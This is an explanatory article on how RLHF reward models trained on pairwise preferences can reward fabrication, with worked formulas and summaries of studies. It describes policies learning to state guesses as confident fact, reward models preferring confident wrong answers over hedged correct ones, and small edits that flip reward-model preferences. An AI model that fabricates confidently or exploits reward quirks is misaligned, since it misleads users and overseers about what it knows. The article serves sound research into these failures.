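# Reward models trained only on pairwise preferences, and whether richer reward signals reduce fabrication

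## How comparisons between answers become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers the model has written, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a single score. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers that score well. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and it remains one stage in the training of chat models.

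Chat models make things up. When asked for a source, a model may give a plausible title and attribute it to a real author who never wrote it. Since 2023, some researchers have partly blamed the reward used in training. In the usual form of RLHF, the reward model learns only which of two answers a person preferred, not how much better it was or why. If these researchers are right, a more informative reward, such as one that penalizes fabrication more heavily or checks answers against documents, should reduce fabrication.

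### The steps of RLHF

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learnt to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model might follow with more questions about capitals.

Later work built on a method from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. The system is old now, but its parts are easy to tell apart.

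1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning. For about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all, the model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

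Researchers call the language model in training the policy, since it amounts to a rule for choosing what to write.

In the second step, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors also gave answers an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and filled in yes/no labels, including "Hallucination". Only the rankings trained the reward model, so a contractor could label an answer as containing invented material without that label directly affecting the reward.

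The rankings reflected the priorities of the researchers, who put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so the rankings also contained a good deal of noise.

Researchers discard the scores because raters use the scale inconsistently. One rater's 5 is another's 6, and a rater who has just read three bad answers may be generous to the fourth. A comparison needs no scale, because the rater only has to pick between two answers shown together. Picking is also much easier than writing a good answer, which Lambert counts among the main reasons preference data works so well. Early work at Anthropic also discarded detail, as InstructGPT did. Raters marked the strength of their preference on an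 eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training. Lambert cautions that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in the set may be wrong.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. No rater ever supplied that number. The training procedure has to infer it from wins and losses, and for this it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

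P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison it minimises

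loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred answer scores three points higher, and 3.05 when it scores three points lower. Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly therefore change it the most, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no further effect.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. The gap between two scores represents how reliably raters would choose one answer over the other, not how bad the losing answer was.

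The resulting scores are useful but imprecise. InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for contractors whose judgements were used in training, and 69.6% of the time for other contractors.

### Training the policy against the scores

With a reward model in hand, reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is the answer the policy writes, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E means the average over many prompts and answers. π is the current policy, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which this stage began, which for InstructGPT was the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref by averaging log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers the policy now writes. If training has made an answer ten times as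 likely as it was at the start, the penalty for that answer is β × 2.3. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point, even when moving further away would earn more reward.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It was trained on a limited range of answers, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce strange text that scores well but that no rater would like. The penalty limits this, but it also keeps the policy close to the starting model's habits, including any bad ones learned from imitation. InstructGPT's full objective also had a third term, which kept some ordinary next-word prediction in training so that the model would not get worse at standard language tests.

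PPO needs yet another network, which estimates how much reward to expect, so that training can tell whether an answer did better or worse than usual. A newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r_i with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

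A_i is the advantage of answer i, and std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the policy writes four answers and only one is right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If one of those three is an honest "I don't know", it gets the same advantage as a fabricated answer, which is why some later work uses rewards with three levels. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect beyond the KL penalty.

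Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Its loss has the same logistic form as the one above.

Training recipes have grown since 2022. Lambert describes Tülu 3, a fully open recipe that uses about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then a short stage of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Developers of reasoning models later used far more computation for this kind of reinforcement learning. A reward learnt from comparisons is therefore one of several sources of reward in a current model, and it matters most where no program can check the answer.

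### Fabrications, mistakes and abstentions

Here, a fabrication is a specific false claim stated as fact without a basis, such as an invented court case or a birth date for someone the model has no information about. An ordinary mistake is also false but has some basis, as when a model makes an error in a long sum or misreads a document it was given. An abstention is an answer such as "I don't know", or a refusal to answer.

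In practice, fabrications are hard to tell apart from mistakes, because a wrong date looks the same whether it came from a guess or a muddled memory. Ouyang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they wanted to measure honesty. They would have had to compare a model's statements with its beliefs, which they couldn't observe, so they measured whether the statements were true instead. Most papers use "hallucination" for both fabrications and many ordinary mistakes.

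They also calculate the hallucination rate in different ways. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 30, its rate is 20% when the wrong answers are divided by all the questions, 29% when divided by the questions it attempted, and 40% when divided by the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model that learns to abstain more often can improve one of these rates without changing another.

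Some papers restrict the count further. InstructGPT's published rate covers only tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Percentages from different papers are rarely comparable unless the definitions match.

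### Schulman's argument

In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, lectured on RLHF at the University of California, Berkeley. Manke, who interviewed him there, reports that he had led the team that developed ChatGPT. The Decoder, an AI news site, published a detailed account of his remarks on truthfulness.

Schulman's first point was about imitation. A pretrained model can be thought of as holding a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it what to do with them. If an example answer uses a fact in the store, the model learns to report what it knows. But if an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo", and the pretraining text never mentioned the film, then on Schulman's account the model learns to produce a confident name where it has no information, even though the answer is correct. The people who write the examples cannot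 avoid this, because they do not know what is in the store. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, had raised much the same problem in December 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, where he noted that the human demonstrator may know more than the model does.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Yoav Goldberg (2023) argued that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". Goldberg limited the claim to questions the model must answer from its own knowledge, excluding tasks like summarising a supplied text or writing a story. For those questions, Goldberg held that reinforcement learning is necessary because the model writes its own answers, and invented answers, being mostly wrong, will score badly in the long run.

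One reader objected in the comments that fine-tuning all of a model's weights would add the missing fact to the store. Another pointed out that in InstructGPT's results, the model trained only by imitation made things up less often than the one trained with RLHF.

Kaplan and colleagues have since tested the imitation account, and their results support the warning better than the explanation. They fine-tuned small open models on 8,000 questions that the model could already answer and 8,000 that it could not. The main model learned about 95% of the new facts, much as the first objector expected. But its accuracy on facts it had already known, and that were not in the training set, rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers left out the unfamiliar questions, this drop did not occur.

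Kaplan and colleagues then asked whether the cause was a learnt habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer. They taught the model invented places, either with city-like names such as "Bergadena" or with random identifiers, and paired each place with a country. Both versions reward answering about something unfamiliar, so such a habit should do equal damage in both. With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, and the random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. This is good evidence about why models lose facts they had, but it doesn't cover Schulman's central case, a question the model could never have answered, because their definition of hallucination excludes it.

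Schulman thought that, on simple questions, a model can often estimate whether it has the answer. Example answers can show it how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, but not when to do so. Reinforcement learning could teach it when, provided that the reward distinguishes finely between answers, but he thought the usual reward model falls short of this. It predicts which of two answers is better but gives no effective signal of how much better, or how much more correct, that answer is. A comparison also doesn't record the reason for the preference. A rater may have preferred an answer for its accuracy, its layout or its friendly tone, and the training data look the same in each case. Long answers are harder to compare because they tend to mix true and false statements, and the fault may be a single error in 100 lines of code.

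Schulman proposed a reward that would punish fabrication more heavily, and also pointed to models that retrieve and cite their sources. Goldberg suggested that such a reward might be very high for a correct answer, fairly low for an abstention and strongly negative for a wrong answer. Goldberg also noted that the reward can't reinforce "I don't know" if the policy never writes it, so some imitation has to come first, and that a policy that learns the phrase may start to use it everywhere.

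Raters also often lack the information to check a claim, and no change to the scale of the reward removes that difficulty. Schulman acknowledged the problem, and said that RLHF therefore rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Later that year, in the abstract of the conference talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the result people want and the one they get. Asking raters how much better an answer is would improve one of those approximations, but it would do little about an invented reference that the rater took to be real, because the rater would then report a strong preference for the wrong answer.

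## What a comparison leaves out

A comparison leaves out three things relevant to Schulman's argument: how much better the preferred answer was, what made it better, and whether either answer was true. With many comparisons, we can learn something about how much better one kind of answer is than another. We can learn less about the raters' reasons, and nothing about whether an answer was true if the raters had no way to check.

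### Scores with no zero point

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, and the zero point can even differ from prompt to prompt. Let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt x, and add it to the scores of all answers to that prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers A and B,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Since the difference is unchanged, r and r′ predict the same preferences and have the same training loss. Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, and concludes that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

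A reward model trained only on pairwise preferences might give 2 points to a correct answer about the capital of France and 2 points to an invented answer about an obscure medieval bishop, because the other answers about the bishop were worse. A developer therefore could not catch fabrications by rejecting every answer below a fixed score.

Comparing answers to different prompts would put the rewards for those prompts on a common scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) tried this in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* and found that it produced better reward models than the usual same-prompt comparisons, especially when the answers to each prompt were much alike. However, their experiments used existing reward models in place of human raters. People may find it harder to judge whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice.

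The arbitrary constant does no direct harm in training because it adds the same amount to the score of every possible answer to a prompt. Training depends on the differences between these scores, which determine when guessing increases the policy's expected reward.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a policy faces a factual question and can either answer it or say "I don't know". If it answers, it is right with probability p and otherwise fabricates. Its expected reward for answering is

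p · r_correct + (1 − p) · r_fabricated

and its reward for abstaining is r_abstain. Answering pays better when the expression above is greater than r_abstain. Subtracting r_fabricated from both sides and dividing by r_correct − r_fabricated gives the condition p > p*, where

p* = (r_abstain − r_fabricated) / (r_correct − r_fabricated)

The answering threshold lies between 0 and 1 whenever abstaining scores better than fabricating and worse than answering correctly. Adding the same constant to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change it.

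The Bradley–Terry formula turns a win rate w into a score gap of ln(w / (1 − w)), so win rates are enough to calculate the threshold. One group of raters might be lenient towards fabrication and another strict.

| Raters | Abstaining beats fabricating | Correct answer beats abstaining | r_abstain − r_fabricated | r_correct − r_abstain | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 90% | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.16 |
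| Strict | 90% | 60% | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

The lenient and strict raters both put a correct answer first, an abstention second and a fabrication last. Both groups' scores also imply that a correct answer beats a fabricated one 93% of the time, so comparing only correct answers with fabricated ones would not tell the groups apart. But on questions where a policy has a 30% chance of being right, one trained on the lenient raters' scores does best to answer, and so fabricates 70% of the time, while one trained on the strict raters' scores does best to abstain.

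The KL penalty blurs the cut-off. Zhao derives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective: it multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r / β) and rescales the results to add up to one. For the choice between answering and abstaining, this gives

odds of answering = starting odds × exp((expected reward for answering − r_abstain) / β)

Suppose the starting model answers a question nine times out of ten, and the policy has an even chance of being right when it answers. A reward based on the strict raters' scores favours abstaining on this question. With β = 0.1, the trained policy almost always abstains, but with β = 1 it still answers 79% of the time.

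Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, since stretching the scores without reordering them does not change which answer is best. That is true when a system chooses among finished answers, as in their experiments, where the reward model picked the highest-scoring of 500. But when a policy can't predict whether its next answer will be right, it has to choose whether to gamble, and the value of a gamble depends on how far apart the outcomes' scores are.

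Economists can measure those distances using a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947, which derives a scale of utility from choices between gambles. Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify fitting a single number, but that people's preferences meet essentially none of its conditions, since they shift over time and with the framing of the question. Applying the method here would mean asking raters how likely an answer must be to be right before they would prefer it to "I don't know". The probability they gave would be p*. Raters are not asked for this probability when they compare two finished answers.

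### What the size of a gap measures

The best reply to Schulman is that comparisons do show how much better an answer is, provided there are enough of them. A single choice doesn't show the size of the gap, but a win rate of 90% indicates a bigger gap than a win rate of 60%. The thresholds in the table above are based on this relationship. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training on unlimited data recovers the win rate of every pair that occurs in the data, provided that some set of scores can reproduce the true win rates and the reward model is flexible enough to express those scores.

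Comparisons do carry some information about how much better one answer is than another, but a win rate measures how consistently raters agree, which can be very different from how much an error matters. Suppose 95% of raters prefer an answer to the same answer with an obvious spelling mistake, but only 55% prefer an answer with the right dose of a drug to one with an invented dose, because few of them know the dose. The spelling mistake then lowers the reward by 2.9 points, and the invented dose lowers it by 0.2.

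According to Sun and colleagues, the formula assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each rater perceives this value with some error and picks whichever answer seems better. It also assumes that the difference between a rater's two errors follows the same bell-shaped curve, the standard logistic distribution, for all prompts, answers and raters. In effect, the scores are measured in units of rater error. If every rater's errors doubled in size, all the gaps between scores would halve and p* would not change.

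The threshold moves when some comparisons are harder to judge than others. Suppose a correct answer is worth one unit more than an abstention, and an abstention one unit more than a fabrication. The policy should then guess only when its chance of being correct exceeds p* = 0.5. But judging a fabrication against an abstention may involve four times as much error, because the rater first has to discover that the claim is false. The win rate for that comparison then implies a gap of 0.25 instead of 1, and p* drops to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The raters dislike fabrication as much as before, but the policy now guesses whenever its chance of being correct exceeds 20%.

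Complete agreement among raters also distorts the scores. If every rater prefers A to B, even slightly, no finite gap between the two scores fits the data perfectly, so training keeps pushing them apart.

A reward model can match all the win rates only if they are consistent with one another. The lenient raters' scores imply that correct answers beat fabricated ones 93% of the time. Suppose that when these raters see the two side by side, both fluent and confident, they pick the correct one only 70% of the time. No scores can then match all three win rates. Pukdee and colleagues show that training in this case finds the closest fit in KL divergence, weighting each kind of pair by its share of the data. If the three kinds are equally common, the closest fit gives abstentions and fabrications the same score and correct answers a score 1.39 points higher. The threshold for answering is then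 zero, so the policy answers whenever it has any chance of being right, even though the raters preferred abstaining to fabricating in 60% of direct comparisons.

Real datasets also contain far too few comparisons per answer to measure an individual answer's win rate. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling, where an answer typically appears in one comparison, with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model. The reward model has to estimate an answer's win rate from similar answers, and a fabricated date closely resembles a correct one. If the comparisons never include abstentions, the data don't determine their score relative to other answers.

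Asking raters other kinds of questions would reveal more. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot show how raters' judgements of different answers vary together, as when people who dislike one hedged answer also dislike the next. Asking raters to choose the best of three answers does show this. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for measuring the strength of a preference directly, through what raters would be willing to pay, though it acknowledges that people often find it hard to put a number on quality. Some earlier methods also adjusted training for strength of preference, but they estimated it with a reward model trained on plain comparisons, so they inherited any errors caused by the gaps in that model.

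### When nobody can tell which answer is true

In the examples so far, raters could at least sometimes recognise a fabrication. Suppose instead that neither the raters nor the reward model can tell a correct date from an invented one. Both dates then get the same score, so answering earns r_answer whatever the value of p. If r_answer is more than r_abstain, the policy does best to answer every question, including those it knows nothing about, and if it is less, the policy does best never to answer. Schulman hoped that reinforcement learning would make use of a model's own sense of what it knows, but under this reward the policy gains nothing by using it.

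Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Let q be the share of fabrications that the reward model recognises, and suppose it scores the rest as if they were correct. An answer now earns less than r_correct only if it is fabricated and the reward model notices, which happens with probability (1 − p) · q. Working through the same steps as before gives a new threshold:

threshold = 1 − (1 − p*) / q

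With the strict raters' scores, the threshold is 0.84 when the reward model detects every fabrication, 0.69 when it detects half, and 0.22 when it detects a fifth. With the lenient raters' scores, the threshold falls to zero once the reward model misses 16% of fabrications.

A heavier penalty for fabrication raises p*, which can partly compensate for fabrications the reward model misses, but if q is zero, no penalty has any effect. A measured value of q may also be too high. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, and an undetected fabrication scores as well as the truth. The fabrications that remain after training are therefore likely to be the ones the reward model is worst at detecting.

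### Why the reason stays hidden

A single comparison can be interpreted in many ways because it doesn't record the rater's reason. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, one careful about uncertainty and the other shorter but missing an important caveat. If the rater prefers the careful answer, the label doesn't show how much they valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers they would choose.

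More comparisons help only if the preferred answer's attributes don't always increase together. Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of length and accuracy, and in every training pair the preferred answer is one unit longer and one unit more accurate. The score gap is 2 points and the predicted win rate is 88% whether the model gives length a weight of 2 and accuracy 0, length 0 and accuracy 2, or each a weight of 1. All three sets of weights fit the training data equally well.

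The reward models differ when comparing a long fabrication with a short correct answer. One that relies on length gives the fabrication an 88% chance of being preferred, while one that relies on accuracy gives it 12%. Only training pairs in which the longer answer was less accurate could have distinguished length from accuracy. Without such pairs, a reward model tends to learn whatever is easiest to detect, and length is much easier to detect than truth. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

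In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with 4 billion parameters on ordinary comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. It chose the better answer in 91.3% of the easy pairs. In the hard pairs, where surface features are a poor guide, it did so only 41.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

To correct this, they edited the preferred answers during training, changing the format, wordiness or tone but keeping the content. If such an edit greatly changed an answer's lead over the rejected one, they gave that pair less weight. The smaller model's score on hard pairs rose from below chance to chance level (50.0%), with almost no loss on easy pairs. A larger model's score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Giving misleading pairs less weight does not add the informative pairs that the data lack.

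Small edits can also reverse a reward model's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In one example, the reward model correctly preferred August 2, 1776, over July 4 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. It switched to the wrong answer after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be misleading and a sentence to the wrong answer calling it helpful and safe.

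Such a warning may change an answer's meaning, so the paraphrasing tests are stronger evidence. In those tests, a language model repeatedly replaced a few influential words with near-synonyms until the preference reversed. Because the researchers searched for edits that worked, the results show that such reversals exist, but not how often they would occur by chance.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, few of them active at once, which people can often interpret. For one leading reward model, a correction trained using this tool restored the right choice in 92% of the TruthfulQA pairs where added sentences had reversed the model's preference, but in only 52% of those where paraphrasing had reversed it.

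Labels that mark a solution as correct or incorrect remove the ambiguity about what the rater meant, but reward models can learn shortcuts from them as well as from comparisons. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models for mathematics trained on such labels. When one of these models chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four tests was 66.5%, compared with 64.4% without selection. When the researchers hid the question from the model, accuracy was still 66.1%. The model was mostly judging whether a solution was internally consistent.

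### Recovering reasons from existing comparisons

Several groups have tried to infer raters' reasons from their choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) look for a short list of written principles that would explain the choices in a dataset. They use a language model to propose principles from the comparisons, group similar ones, and keep one from each group. They then test these principles on the data and discard those that do poorly. To judge the final list, they have a language model use it to choose between the answers in each pair, and count how often the model's choice matches the original rater's.

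*Inverse Constitutional AI* uses the method to detect biases in human feedback, but it scores a list of principles only by how many choices the list reproduces, so it can't distinguish between principles that reproduce the same choices. If the longer answers in a dataset are also the more accurate ones, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more accurate answer" score equally. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that a small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation in such data and holds across topics, which makes short lists like these more plausible as summaries.

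Researchers can also examine the reward model itself. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs applied sparse autoencoders to a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic. Switching off a feature for "I don't know" raised the score of one preferred answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France also raised its score, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake, while adding web addresses lowered it.

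Riggs changed the features and the reward model's scores changed, which is evidence that these features help cause the scores. However, they explained only part of the differences between answers. Riggs also describes the model as weak, so stronger reward models may not share its quirks.

A reader then looked for the same patterns in the training data. The phrase "I don't know" appeared only in the preferred answer in 165 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 230. For web addresses the counts were 199 and 940. Pukdee and colleagues show that, if preferred and rejected answers are independent, an answer's Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as the preferred answer to how often it appears as the rejected one. By that rough measure, "I don't know" lowers the score by 0.33 points and a web address lowers it by 1.55. The raters may have had good reasons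 in each case, such as a dead link or an easy question left unanswered, but the reward model learnt to give links lower scores in general. That would make it awkward to use as a starting point for training a model to cite its sources.

The largest of these studies, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), analysed seven datasets. It used a sparse autoencoder to find how paired answers differed and a language model to describe each difference in words, then estimated each difference's effect on the win rate with length held constant. One dataset came from LMArena, where the public votes on chatbot answers. In that dataset, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points.

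These features seem to capture something real about raters' preferences. In one dataset, some raters had written explanations of their choices, which the method did not use. About 60% of those explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The descriptions also helped improve safety. Relabelling the LMArena votes in which users had favoured harmful answers over refusals improved a safety score by 37%, with no loss in general performance.

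Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are correlations, but add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the rater's choice. They also point out that a dataset can measure a preference only where its paired answers differ. So if both answers in every pair attempt the question, the data contain no preference about abstaining.

Their analysis provides little evidence about fabrication because they tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers. They reasoned that correctness may dominate raters' choices on such questions, and that the numerical summaries of text their method uses are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four features to their reward models: an answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. With them, the best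 result at predicting raters' choices in HH-RLHF rose from below 0.74 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but none of these features depends on whether the answer is true.

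## How preference rewards treat fabricated and uncertain answers

When raters can't check a claim, they have to choose between answers on grounds other than truth, and confident wording is likely one of them. If raters tend to pick the more confident of two answers, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and the policy will learn to state its guesses as facts. Researchers have found evidence of bias at each of these steps, though rarely at all of them in one experiment.

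### Raters and confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how people judge generated answers that vary in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive answers. Assertiveness also affected which errors they marked, which is more worrying for fabrication. A developer can tell raters to care more about false claims, but that won't help if a confident tone stops raters from noticing them.

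The same study found that overall preference scores reflect many types of error but underweight factual errors and inconsistency. Penalizing fabrication too lightly lowers the answering threshold p*.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 96% of the time after "I am certain it's", 64% after "I believe it's", and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". For several other phrases with "maybe", the rate was 0%. Most of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. For example, two phrases with nearly the same meaning, "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I'm fairly sure it's", got 52% and 68%.

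People are right to rely less on an answer that comes with a warning. But when a rater compares two answers, one that nobody would act on can look unhelpful even if its doubt is justified. That would fit the lower win rate of uncertain or deflecting answers in HH-RLHF. These results all concern tone. They make it plausible that raters would choose a fabrication over an honest "I don't know", but none is a direct test of that choice.

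### Reward models and hedged answers

The evidence for reward models is more direct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another*. Four were recent and among the best available, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The fifth was an older model built on the small network DeBERTa.

The researchers took questions from four public test sets covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. They wrote each answer in two ways, as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A reward model that is competent at the task, they argued, should score the four possible combinations in this order:

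r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U marks added uncertainty. Adding uncertainty should slightly lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one.

All five reward models reversed the last part of this order, scoring a wrong answer significantly higher when it was stated flatly than when it was stated with doubt. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. In those cases, a model that had scored the correct answer higher when both answers were equally direct now gave the higher score to the confident wrong answer.

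The effect on a policy follows from the same kind of calculation as the answering threshold. Suppose the policy has a probability p of being right, and chooses between stating its answer directly and hedging it. Let g = r(I+U) − r(I) be what hedging gains when the answer is wrong, and c = r(C) − r(C+U) be what it costs when the answer is right. Hedging earns more on average when (1 − p) · g > p · c, which for positive g and c means

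p < g / (g + c)

If g and c are equal, hedging raises the expected reward whenever the policy is more likely to be wrong than right. If g is a quarter of c, hedging raises it only when the policy's chance of being right is below 20%. If g is negative and c is positive, as is typical for all five reward models, hedging lowers the expected reward at every value of p, so even a policy that can detect its own uncertainty gets a higher expected reward by not expressing it.

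The wrong answers in this experiment were short answers to test questions. The results are therefore good evidence about how reward models score expressions of uncertainty, including their tendency to score confident wrong answers above hesitant correct ones. They are weaker evidence about how reward models score a long answer that contains one invented reference.

### Removing the bias from a reward model

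Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the bias without retraining the reward models. As a reward model reads an answer, it builds up an internal state, a long list of numbers h, which its last layer turns into a score. The researchers averaged h over many hedged answers and over the same answers stated directly. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction d that represents hedging. This is called a linear probe. They then subtracted that direction from the internal state before the model computed its score:

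h_new = h − α · (d · h) · d

The number d · h measures how strongly the state points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. If d · h is 2, then α = 0.5 reduces it to 1, α = 1 reduces it to 0, and α = 1.5 overshoots to −1.

With α = 1, the correction reduced the bias in all five models. Hedged correct answers won more often, and so did hedged wrong answers against direct wrong ones. The corrected models still preferred the direct version on questions where they ranked the plain answers correctly, but now preferred the hedged version where they ranked them wrongly. So the reward models' scores seem to have contained some usable information about their reliability, which the preference for directness had masked.

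In a second test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between that label and whether the answer was correct. A correlation of 1 would mean that confidence and correctness always rise together, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
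|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The correction more than doubled the correlation for one model. For the two Llama models, which were already the best calibrated, full removal discarded useful information and made the correlation much worse. At α = 1.5 the correlation was close to zero for every model. A developer would therefore have to tune α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers. Even the best correlation, 0.39, is fairly weak.

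The correction for hedging left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%. When the corrected and uncorrected reward models chose different answers on that benchmark, a language model acting as judge rated the corrected model's choices as expressing more uncertainty, so the effect carried over to new kinds of prompt. But Fein and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected reward models, so we don't know whether a policy would learn to hedge when it is unsure or to open every answer with "I'm not entirely sure".

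*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) did go on to train policies. The researchers had found that reward models favour high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer, and that RLHF leads policies to overstate their confidence. They proposed two changes to PPO training:

- PPO-M changes the reward model. Its training data include explicit confidence scores, so that it can learn to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.
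- PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning. The adjustment depends on how far the current reward is above or below a running average of past rewards.

Both methods reduced calibration error, the mismatch between stated confidence and actual performance, while general performance stayed comparable to standard PPO. That is a better result than a corrected reward model alone, but it only concerns confidence. A policy could invent just as many references as before and state lower confidence in them. PPO-C also relies on the reward model to judge answer quality, so it will treat a fabrication that scores well as deserving high confidence.

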